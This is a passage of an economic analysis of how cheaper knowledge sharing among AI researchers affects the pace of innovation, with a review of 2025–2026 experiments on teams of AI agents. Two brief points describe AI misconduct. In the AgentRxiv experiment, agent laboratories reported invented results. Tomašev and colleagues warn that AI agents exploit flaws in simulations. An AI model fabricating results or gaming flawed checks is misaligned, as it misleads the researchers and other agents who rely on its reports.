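When m is 10, the result is 1.8, and no value of m gives more than 2. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for saved time. Its result, not m, multiplies δ in the idea production function.

For other values, the factor is (w m^q + 1 − w)^(1/q), where w is the weight of thinking and q = 1 − 1/elasticity. The table uses equal weights.

| Elasticity of substitution | m = 1.67 | m = 10 | Unlimited m |
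|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.27 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.28 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.32 | 4.6 | No limit |

Forecasters who expect millions of AI researchers need to know the elasticity, because the results in the table's last column vary widely with it. The elasticity matters much less for the gain from saved time, which falls from 1.67 to about 1.3 at every elasticity in the table from 0.5 upwards.

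The cap on the speed-up also depends on the weight given to experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cap is 1 divided by that weight, so a weight of 75 percent gives a cap of 1.3 and a weight of 10 percent gives a cap of 10. The right weights depend on which input is scarce now. A reader of Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI company that has today's computers but only one slow researcher, Bob. With equal weights, such a formula would imply that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues could speed up Bob's progress only a few times, yet real companies already progress far faster than Bob would.

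Inventors who benefited from the Penny Post still had to build and test their inventions, so their patents already reflect this limit. Putting the historical estimate of m = 3 through the formula would count the limit twice. But that estimate is extrapolated from a 12-fold fall in cost to a 1,000-fold one, and it is too high if a cap of 2 applies.

### Estimates for AI and for laboratory science

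In AI research, experiments are mostly training runs, which use computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two replace each other easily, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew over this period. If progress depends on experiments near the size of those models, each experiment became more expensive, and the estimated elasticity is about zero, meaning that computing and researchers can barely replace each other.

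The data can't show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing as training. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate depends on how that number changed.

Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are essential. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so researchers can run fewer such experiments than ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which gives a cap of at least 32 with equal weights. That range is his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, about what they could do with abundant thinking.

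For science more widely, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of fields and found a typical elasticity of about 0.5. That study compared the contributions of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about thinking and instruments. Jones also suggests asking whether progress took off when an important research task became vastly easier. A computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that pace.

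Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, than in drug development or particle physics. Software testing is also digital. Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can go through the whole software development cycle thousands of times without touching the physical world.

Jones's caps are higher than the fixed-experiment formula would give, because he lets a laboratory move money to whatever is limiting its progress. If half the budget goes on thinking and thinking becomes free, the laboratory can double its experiments, and the cap rises from 2 to 4. This flexibility makes little difference when the gain is modest, as an m of 1.67 gives 1.27 instead of 1.25.

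Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computing power only if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made that research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. A one-off gain from sharing would speed up research without changing either percentage.

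### Weak links

Research involves many tasks besides thinking and experimenting. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the production of both goods and ideas as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, which they call weak links. In the simplest version of the model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

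Jones and Tonetti's account of US growth shows how much it matters to automate more tasks. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they used for tasks already automated, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool to identify which tasks businesses automated each year.

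Cheaper sharing improves a limited set of tasks, such as finding, reading and explaining results. Once sharing is 100 times cheaper, making it 1,000 times cheaper adds little. Extending it to another task could add more, for example if laboratory robots recorded every movement so that other robots could repeat an experiment exactly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction between efficiency, which gets more research from the same computing power, and capability, which shrinks the share of tasks only people can do; cheaper sharing mainly improves efficiency.

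Benjamin Jones's model shows how much capability can matter. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of people's current research tasks, progress could be at most 4 times as fast. If they took over 90 percent, it could be 225 times as fast.

Economists disagree about how soon automation will remove the weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues past patterns, but becomes explosive around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors would make growth explosive within six years. Neither result depends on AI systems sharing knowledge more easily.

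### Experiments that have to wait for one another

Even with unlimited laboratories, researchers would have to run some experiments in sequence. Suppose a project needs six month-long experiments, each depending on the previous result, with a month of thinking before each one. The project takes 12 months. Tripling the speed of thinking cuts this to eight months, but faster thinking alone cannot cut it below six.

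Researchers could save more time by running possible follow-up experiments before they know which ones they need. In a sequence of six experiments where each result leads to one of three next steps, covering every possibility takes 364 experiments instead of six. That would be affordable for small computer simulations but not for clinical trials, and it is impossible if one experiment produces the material for the next.

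The idea production function ignores this limit. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers produce ideas 1,000 times as fast, however long each experiment takes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. In his model, existing tools limit how much research effort people or AI systems can divide up, coordinate and put back together, and effort beyond that limit doesn't help.

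Easier sharing relaxes the part of this limit that comes from coordination. Trammell thinks that switching from people to AI could bring a "large one-time jump" in how many researchers can usefully work together. But some calculations in each training run still have to wait for earlier ones.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell also said that large research teams are inefficient partly because human brains communicate slowly. Forecasts that assume the same inefficiency for AI systems may therefore be too pessimistic. In the idea production function, this would mean a higher λ as well as m.

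Nobody has measured how much of research has to happen in sequence. Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* suggests studying the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Researchers could have found the past improvements all at the same time if those improvements work independently, but they probably had to find them in order if each works only in combination with earlier ones.

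### Running fewer, better experiments

The cap of 2 assumes that each idea takes as many experiments as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers can replace some experiments with more careful design and selection. Davidson adds that they can run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Shared results should help with all this, because they show what has already worked or failed.

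If each experiment goes e times as far, the formula becomes

1 / (0.5/m + 0.5/e)

If a fifth of experiments repeat ones that already failed elsewhere, and shared logs prevent this, then e is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the cap rises from 2 to 2.5. With an m of 1.67, output rises by a factor of 1.43 instead of 1.25. Without saving any experiments, m would have to be 2.5 to get the same result. Including this gain both here and in the earlier correction for duplication would count it twice.

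The gain of 1.3 from wider choice is also of this kind, since it comes from testing better pairs of ideas with the same number of tests. It should therefore multiply the formula's result rather than be included in m. With a saved-time gain of 1.67 and an e of 1, the formula gives 1.25, so the total gain is 1.25 × 1.3, or about 1.6.

How far thinking can replace experiments depends on the subject. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that thinking works well as a replacement when a few underlying factors explain most of what happens. If a drug's effect depended on three properties of the molecule, a few dozen tests might be enough to predict the effects of other molecules, but researchers would have to test them all if each behaved in its own way. Cunningham notes that many subjects that looked complicated turned out to have a simple structure, but researchers may need a lot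 of data to discover it.

### Checking what works

When ideas become easier to produce, more of them wait to be tested. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that AI could simply move the backlog to laboratory experiments. AI can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but checking each one requires demanding calculations or making the material.

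Many ideas also fail when researchers try them. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and receives 100 proposals, 10 of which work. Easier sharing then triples the number of proposals, but only 5 percent of the additional ones work. The laboratory now has 300 proposals, 20 of which work. If it can't tell which ones those are and tests 100 at random, it will find fewer than seven on average, compared with 10 before.

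Filtering the proposals in simulation before testing them would help. If the simulation rejected half the bad proposals and none of the good ones, 160 would remain, and testing 100 of those would find 12 or 13 good ones. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations this way but not as a replacement for real tests, because simulations are often crude and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws.

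Drug development shows how expensive checking can be. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. Trial volunteers are also hard to recruit, and if AI produces treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to choose from. But checking can also get cheaper, and sequencing a human genome now costs several orders of magnitude less than it used to.

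Researchers may also check their own work less thoroughly. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models a researcher deciding how long to keep improving one project before looking for the next. When the minimum time a project takes falls, the researcher stops improving each project sooner, because starting another becomes more worthwhile. When the optional improvements become faster, the net effect is more thorough projects. AI that helps researchers test their results may therefore improve quality more than AI that helps them finish a first version.

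AI is already causing problems for peer review, according to Tomašev and colleagues, although it can also take over some checking, especially of computer code and formal proofs. In other areas, its mistakes can do serious harm. In a talk for the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones said that 98 percent is an excellent exam score, but a rocket can fail because of the other 2 percent. He added that people find it hard to check an AI system's answers outside their own expertise.

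### Why firms might not share or innovate

A firm may earn more by keeping a discovery secret, even when sharing it would be easy. Cunningham illustrates this with a simple model of 1,000 workers, who each produce 12 units with the best method and 10 with the second-best. If only one worker knows the best method, that worker can hire the others for 10 units each and keep the remaining 2, for a total profit of about 2,000 units. If everyone learns the method, total output is the same but the profit disappears.

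Cunningham therefore expects AI companies to use many discoveries themselves or license them to partners, instead of selling everyone access to the systems that made them. He also expects a rush to patent discoveries, including some that others would soon have made anyway.

If rivals can copy discoveries quickly, firms may do less research. Suppose a discovery costs $3 million and earns $1 million a year until a rival copies it. It is worth pursuing with a five-year lead but not a two-year one. Cheaper sharing within the firm may offset this by making research less expensive. If the cost fell to $1.5 million, even a two-year lead would be profitable.

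In his interview, Trammell described a family of growth models in which innovation has to be slow enough for each innovator to profit from a temporary monopoly. AI companies face a version of this problem, because customers switch quickly when a rival releases a better model. Still, if he had to choose, Trammell would say models in which growth depends on the amount of research are closer to the truth.

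Using AI models as researchers may also make secrets easier to keep. Human researchers sometimes leave a company to start a competitor, but Trammell notes that AI models presumably won't. That could encourage companies to invest in research, but it would also close off one way knowledge reaches other firms.

### When AI advice replaces learning

People may also contribute less to common knowledge if they can get answers from AI. A programmer who fixes an unusual bug might post the solution on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, mostly for other people's benefit. Suppose she posts one in ten of the solutions she works out herself. If AI starts solving 80 percent of her bugs, she will post 80 percent fewer solutions, and each remaining post would have to be five times as useful to make up for it.

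Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this process:

1. To make good decisions, people need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how bonds work and how much risk they can afford.
2. The effort of learning about their own situation also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
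3. AI gives people advice about their own situation, so they make less effort and contribute less.
4. General knowledge goes out of date without new contributions. As it declines, people gain less from learning and make even less effort.

If AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning, general knowledge eventually disappears. The advice then becomes useless, because people need general knowledge to apply it. In the model, people are usually best off with moderately accurate AI. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a policy based on this result, which would temporarily ban agentic AI and then permanently limit its accuracy.

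In the model, however, more effective sharing of what people learn always makes them better off and reduces the risk of collapse. The harm comes from advice that replaces learning, and such advice can spread at the same time as better tools for sharing.

The prediction of collapse depends heavily on the assumption that human learning is the main source of new general knowledge. If AI adds knowledge too, collapse is less likely, though according to MIT's summary, public knowledge still erodes unless AI's contribution is very strong. Activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia has declined, which fits the model but doesn't show that total knowledge is shrinking, since people may be learning and recording things elsewhere. The mechanism applies least to a team of AI agents that record all their work automatically, because their contributions don't depend on anyone choosing to post.

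### Inside one firm and across the economy

An AI company can let all copies of its AI system read the same logs without losing profit to rivals. Sharing between companies depends on secrecy, patents and contracts, which easier communication doesn't change.

Suppose the 100 specialists in the earlier example, each with 100 ideas of their own, work for ten firms of ten people. If nobody shares, some specialist knows both ideas in about 1 percent of all possible pairs. If everyone shares perfectly within their own firm, each firm's specialists all know the same 1,000 ideas, and the share rises to about 10 percent. The other 90 percent of pairs combine ideas from different firms.

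With perfect judgement and a thin tail, specialists who share within their firms test pairs about 1.4 times as valuable as those they would test alone. Sharing between firms as well would multiply that value by a further 1.3. Ten firms that keep secrets may also repeat one another's failed experiments, however well each shares internally.

Gains within the leading companies may therefore take a long time to reach everyone else. Benjamin Jones points out that an economy also has weak links. If research makes software much better but barely improves health care or construction, people spend a growing share of their money on those two, and economic growth slows towards their pace.

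## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Since 2025, several research groups have measured what AI agents gain from sharing what they learn. They give agents a research problem that a computer can score, then compare agents that can see one another's results with agents that work alone. This is close to the comparison between the two communities of 1,000. The main difference is that the agents working alone share nothing, while human researchers share a good deal.

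### Laboratories that read one another's papers

In an early demonstration, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server for AI agents. Each "laboratory" was a group of agents, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, that read papers, ran experiments and wrote up the results. Their task was to find better ways to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, which on its own solved 70.2 percent of 500 mathematics problems.

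One laboratory of AI agents wrote 40 papers, consulting five of its own earlier ones each time, and raised the score to 78.2 percent. When it had no access to its earlier papers, the score stalled just below 74 percent. Because this comparison involved only one laboratory, it shows the benefit of a laboratory consulting its own work, not of sharing between laboratories.

Three laboratories that shared a server, and wrote 40 papers each, reached 79.8 percent. They passed 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the seven papers are a count for each laboratory, as the 40 are, the three had written about 21 between them by then, almost as many as the single laboratory. The apparent threefold speed-up would then come from working at the same time, with roughly the same total effort. Over the whole run, the three laboratories cost $280, compared with $92 for the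 one.

The average laboratory's score is a better test of sharing. Laboratories that shared papers averaged 78.7 percent, and three others that worked alone averaged 77.4 percent, a gap of six or seven problems out of 500. Some of the papers reported invented results, so Schmidgall and Moor had to check the code and output behind each score by hand. On a shared server, one false result can mislead every laboratory that reads it.

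### The same number of experiments

Comparing total effort is easier when both sides run the same number of experiments. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared a team of nine agents with a single agent, Autoresearch, over an equal number of experiments. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six of the team's agents ran experiments, and the other three analysed the results and proposed new experiments. All nine could see a shared record of the best program so far, every experiment, and every known dead end.

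In one task, a team of agents and a single agent each tried to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score measures how badly the trained model predicts text, so lower is better. Both started at 0.998. The team reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments and the single agent in 65, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

That figure is sensitive to small differences in score, because progress was slow by then and even a tiny difference corresponds to many experiments. After 50 experiments, the team was at 0.9777 and the single agent at 0.9790. Rerunning an identical program typically shifts the score by 0.0007, so one run of each can't establish a gap of 0.0013. Gao and colleagues also ran the team three times to check its consistency. The runs finished at 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780, so one had still not reached 0.978 after 64 experiments.

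The best-replicated result comes from a protein task. Gao and colleagues ran a team of agents and a single agent three times each from the same starting program, and every team run beat every single-agent run. The average correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.838 for the team and 0.809 for the single agent.

Gao and colleagues also ran the training task without sharing. Six agents that could not see one another's work split 50 experiments, and the best reached only 0.9833. Five of the six began by discovering that halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) helps. Gao and colleagues estimate that this duplication used up about a third of the budget. Eliminating it would multiply useful effort by 1.5, more than the correction of 1.2 suggested earlier as an upper limit. But each agent ran only about eight experiments, so repeating the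 first step took up an unusually large share of the work. In a longer project, that share would be smaller.

The full team also had its three analysts, so its score of 0.9777 isn't the right comparison for the isolated agents. Gao and colleagues tested a version without analysts, in which five agents sharing a record reached 0.9817. Measured from the starting score of 0.998, those five improved the program by 11 percent more than the six isolated agents did. Most of the full team's advantage over isolated agents therefore disappeared when the analysts were removed, although each figure comes from a single run.

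Sharing may matter more once the easy improvements are gone. When the team and the single agent both started from the team's best program and the same list of dead ends, the team made seven further improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a more careful measurement of the starting point. The single agent made none in 100 experiments and never proposed the change that gave the team its first success.

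### How many independent agents a team is worth

Another way to measure the effect of sharing is to count how many agents working alone it takes to match a team. Park, Kontonis and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), using ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves a whole game, and gave each agent the same number of moves whether it worked alone or in a team. Team members could write to a shared log, and a team counted as solving a game if any member solved it.

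Teams of three solved 4.6 percent of games on average, compared with 1.4 percent for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for the best of five. Park and colleagues calculate that it would take 13 independent agents (4.3 times as many) to match a team of three and 33 (6.6 times as many) to match a team of five.

Two of the 25 games account for nearly 90 percent of the gain for teams of five. Single agents never solved one of these games in 64 attempts, while teams solved it 65 percent of the time. The figure of 33 independent agents also depends on two other games, each of which single agents solved once in 64 attempts. If they had solved each of those games twice, about 21 independent agents would have matched the team. If they had never solved them, no number of independent agents would have matched it. Sharing helped a lot on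 a few games, but the multiple of 6.6 is very uncertain.

Teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. Counting tokens instead of agents lowers the multiples to 3.8 and 4.9. Teams did worse with small budgets because coordination took up too much of their effort. On the two games where Park and colleagues varied the budget, five agents splitting one agent's moves did worse than a single agent with all the moves.

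The logs from another task show agents recombining each other's ideas. The agents had three hours to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the message and rewrote the method from scratch, making it fast enough to work. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The best of 20 three-agent teams filled 94.5 percent of the rectangle on average, compared with 88.3 percent for the best of 60 agents working alone.

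In a third task, a team of four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. One of the team's last improvements came from combining the leading design with a version that had already fallen behind, which an agent working alone on that version could not have done.

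### One big team or several small ones

The largest of these studies, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers 12 tasks, including formal proofs, groundwater pollution and code for graphics chips. The agents ran on an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, usually for 12 hours each. For each task, Wang and colleagues ran about 100 independent agents and about ten teams of ten. Team members had no assigned roles but could post notes on a forum and read one another's.

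One team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks and scored 10 percent higher on average. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 independent agents on ten tasks and scored 27 percent higher on average.

Wang and colleagues put all 100 agents into one team on four tasks. That team scored lower than the best of ten separate teams of ten on every task, and lower than the best of 100 independent agents on two. Enlarging the team from 64 to 100 agents lowered its score on all four. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying, which draws a big group towards one solution, as in the experiments with fully connected people. However, they ran the biggest teams only once or twice per task, and the forum's index showed those agents only the newest and unread posts. Teams of ten are also not always best. On Graph Node Classification, where agents write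 a program that sorts the points of a network into categories, two teams of 50 both got the maximum score of 100.

### The mean-plus-variance model

A simple model explains why several small teams did better. Suppose that the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best of N attempts is then

μ + σ a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The first ten attempts therefore add more to the best score than the next 90.

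An attempt can come from one agent or from a whole team. With a budget of B agents in teams of k, there are B/k attempts, each with the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of a team of that size. The expected best score is

μ_k + σ_k a_(B/k)

Independent agents benefit most from luck because they make the most attempts, but their average result is low. One big team makes only one attempt, so it doesn't benefit from luck and depends on its average result. Several small teams have a higher average than single agents and still make several attempts.

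On Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8) and teams of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). For the best of 100 single agents, the model predicts 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7, and the measured value was 81.5. For the best of ten teams, it predicts 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1, and the measured value was 95.1.

If teams and single agents had the same standard deviation, a team's mean would have to be only 0.97 standard deviations higher (2.51 minus 1.54) for ten teams to beat 100 single agents.

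### Turning a score into a speed-up

The same model can convert a team's score into an equivalent number of independent agents. On Graph Node Classification, a team's mean score is (79.0 − 52.1)/11.8, or about 2.3, standard deviations above a single agent's. The best of about 55 independent agents would be expected to score that far above the mean. A team of ten that shares its work therefore does as well as 5.5 times as many agents working independently.

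The measured scores imply a somewhat higher speed-up. The best of 50 agents scored 76.8 on average and the best of 100 scored 81.5, so reaching 79.0 would take about 70 agents, a speed-up of 7.

The table shows the same check for all 12 tasks. Where the team's score lies between two measured values, the number of agents is interpolated on a logarithmic scale.

| Task | Average team of ten | Best of 10 agents | Best of 50 | Best of 100 | Speed-up |
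|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity survey analysis | 22.3 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 33.1 | 1.3 |
| Tracing groundwater pollution | 76.5 | 79.9 | 87.9 | 89.3 | Below 1 |
| Graph Node Classification | 79.0 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 7 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.3 | 74.5 | 76.6 | 77.3 | Below 1 |
| Formal proofs | 23.2 | 12.2 | 17.7 | 19.0 | Above 10 |
| Balancing load between chips | 0.643 | 0.720 | 0.750 | 0.750 | Below 1 |
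| Choosing which data to label | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.540 | 0.560 | 2.2 |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.88 | 6.00 | 2.1 |
| Chip code: linear attention | 13.12 | 11.21 | 11.77 | 11.83 | Above 10 |
| Chip code: text generation | 1.33 | 1.77 | 2.12 | 2.36 | Below 1 |
| Chip code: image model | 6.74 | 5.65 | 6.20 | 6.29 | Above 10 |
| Designing a stiff beam | 11.60 | 11.06 | 11.44 | 11.50 | Above 10 |

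The median speed-up is about 2, but it varies widely between tasks. On four tasks, it took fewer than ten independent agents to match the team, and on four others it took more than 100. Graph Node Classification illustrates the method well, but its speed-up is well above the median.

Some of the spread arises because the best score rises very slowly as agents are added, so a small difference in score can convert to a huge difference in the number of agents. On the beam task, the team scored 1 percent more than the best of 100 agents, which counts as a more than tenfold speed-up.

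The model is also inaccurate when scores are far from normally distributed. On the linear attention task, single agents' scores clustered just below 12. The team's mean was 1.8 standard deviations above theirs, which the model would treat as matching the best of about 17 agents, a speed-up of 1.7. But even the best of 100 agents scored less than the average team. It is therefore better to use the measured curve than the formula, and to report several tasks instead of one.

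The extra computing that teams use reduces the speed-up further. Depending on the task, team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as agents working alone. If a team of 10 did as well as 20 independent agents, but each member used twice as many tokens, sharing would save no tokens.

### Tasks on which teams do worse

Whether a team of agents helps depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team the same total computing power as a single agent.

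Compared with a single agent, the teams' results ranged from 81 percent better to 70 percent worse. The largest improvement was on financial analysis, where a coordinator could divide the work into separate parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse on planning in a game, where each step depends on the one before, because splitting the computing power left each agent with too little to think the plan through.

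The 70 percent decline is weak evidence against sharing, however, because it comes from agents that didn't communicate. Their arrangement did worst of the four on the planning task and multiplied errors the most, by a factor of 17, compared with 4 when a coordinator checked the work. Communication seems to have reduced the harm from splitting up a task that was better left whole.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues switched to a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained little or nothing on tasks that were easy for that model.

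A coordinator can also make a team perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested teams in which a coordinator assigned all the work and the other agents reported only to it. On all three tasks they report, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents, because workers sat idle waiting for instructions and learned of one another's findings only through the coordinator. The results probably differ from those on the financial task because nobody can divide up an open-ended search in advance.

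Teams also need a way to tell which results are good. Park and colleagues found that a team of two did no better than two independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where agents can't easily rank their partial solutions. Two of Wang and colleagues' tasks gave agents no official score until the end. The speed-up was 2.2 for choosing which data to label and below 1 for balancing load.

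### When a shared history holds a team back

A team that keeps everything it has learned can still get stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four tasks and compared one agent, four independent agents, and a team of four that could see one another's programs and scores, spending the same amount of money on each setup. Progress slowed in all three as the record of past attempts grew. In one programming contest, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the amount of reasoning behind each proposal fell by three-quarters.

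The remedy was to delete everything except the best program and restart the agents with empty memories. To test it, Tan and colleagues took runs that had stalled on the contest and let each agent make 30 more proposals, with or without its memory.

| Starting point | Gain if agents keep their history | Gain if they restart | Cost of keeping and of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 and $3.44 |
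| Four independent agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 and $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 and $15.32 |

Restarting helped in every case and cost little more than half as much as running without restarts, because the agents had less to reread. Averaged over the four tasks, a team that restarted three times scored 10 percent higher than independent agents that never restarted.

That 10 percent combines the effects of sharing and forgetting, and forgetting may explain most of it in this contest. The team gained the most from restarting, but it also started from a lower score. After the restart, it averaged about 1,040,000 points, slightly below the independent agents' 1,053,000. There were only three repetitions, and their results varied widely, so these averages don't show which approach was better.

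This complicates the case for sharing complete logs. A long record can slow agents down even when reading it takes little compute, because old attempts bias what they try next. A searchable archive might avoid the problem if agents start with an empty memory and look up only what they need. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, because they deleted the earlier attempts completely.

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer run in which a shared record drew agents towards one idea. Thirteen AI workers, using Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, spent nearly 12 days trying to set up a small language model from the contents of 141 existing ones, without training it. They published 1,703 contributions, including failures, hypotheses and checks of one another's work. Their best method cut the model's prediction error from 3.39 to 1.90, compared with about 1.0 for a trained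 model of similar size.

The workers constantly built on one another's work. The best method drew on a chain of 144 earlier contributions, and four-fifths of the links in that chain connected work by different accounts. But about 98 percent of the improvement came from the first 18 of the 1,124 scored results, before eight of the 13 workers had started.

By the sixth day, more than a third of activity was on variations of one idea. The researchers then gave the workers a display of neglected approaches and told eight of them to consult it first. Within a few hours, one worker got the best result so far with a method that the others had largely ignored. This suggests that a shared record works better when it shows agents what nobody is trying, although the researchers changed the instructions and the display at almost the same time.

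Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group, so their run can't show whether sharing made the workers faster. Without sharing, the same workers might have reached 1.90 just as quickly, or they might never have reached it.

### What the experiments leave open

In all of these studies, a computer can score the results, at least at the end. Most research has no such scorer, and the evidence from Terminal-Bench suggests that sharing helps less without one. The runs also last only hours or days, so they can show how quickly a team reaches a good solution, but not whether easier sharing permanently raises the rate of innovation or only gives it a one-time boost.

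The teams differ from single agents in other ways besides sharing. Park and colleagues told team members to try different approaches, and Gao and colleagues gave their teams analysts. Either change might help even without sharing. Wang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of communication, since they added only a short note about the forum to each team member's instructions. But even that note encouraged agents to check what others had tried.

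The experiments may understate the value of sharing because the agents on a team usually start as identical copies with the same information. Unlike human specialists, who start with different knowledge, they can share only what they discover during the run.

The biggest gap is that no study compares AI sharing with human collaboration. The speed-up of 5.5 on Graph Node Classification compares easy sharing with no sharing, while m compares it with human sharing. Suppose ten agents who could share only as well as people do would match 30 independent agents. The team with the forum matched 55, so m would be 55/30, or about 1.8. If human-style sharing let the ten agents match 50, m would be 1.1. The speed-ups from these experiments are therefore too high to use as m unless human-style sharing has no benefit.

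### The missing experiment

Researchers could measure m more directly by adding a group of AI agents that communicate as slowly as people. The experiment could work like this:

1. **Give the agents different knowledge.** All of them run on the same model, but each receives a different set of specialist documents, so that they have something to share from the start.
2. **Form three kinds of team.** In one, ten agents work without any contact. In another, they share everything, including full logs. In the third, they can only send written messages, and have to pay a human price for reading them.
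3. **Set that price.** In the restricted teams, reading 1.2 words from a colleague uses up as much time as writing one, which matches the ratio between human reading and speaking speeds. Agents reason by writing, so this slows communication without slowing thought.
4. **Keep everything else equal.** All teams get the same total time, computing power and number of experiments, and the same advice about trying different approaches. Reading and writing messages count against the budget.
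5. **Vary the tasks.** Some show agents their score as they work, some reveal it only at the end, and some make them wait for each result, as a laboratory would.
6. **Measure the time to a fixed result.** The researchers choose several target scores in advance. If the restricted teams reach a target in nine hours and the fully connected ones in six, m is 1.5 for that target.

Small differences in score matter here, so the experiment needs many teams. On Graph Node Classification, the standard deviation between teams was 8.5 points. With ten teams of each kind, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be 3.8 points, almost as large as the 4.7 points gained by going from 50 independent agents to 100. Forty teams of each kind would halve that standard error. At the $18 per agent that Wang and colleagues paid, 120 teams of ten would cost about $22,000 for one task and $260,000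 for 12.

Restricted agents only imitate people, so the researchers could check the imitation by having people do a few of the same tasks, some in teams and others alone. If people gained much more from working together than the restricted agents did, the restrictions would be too severe and the estimate of m too high. The restricted agents should also spend roughly the same share of their time communicating as human researchers do, about 40 percent by the central estimate. If they spent only 5 percent, they would be behaving more like the isolated group than like people.
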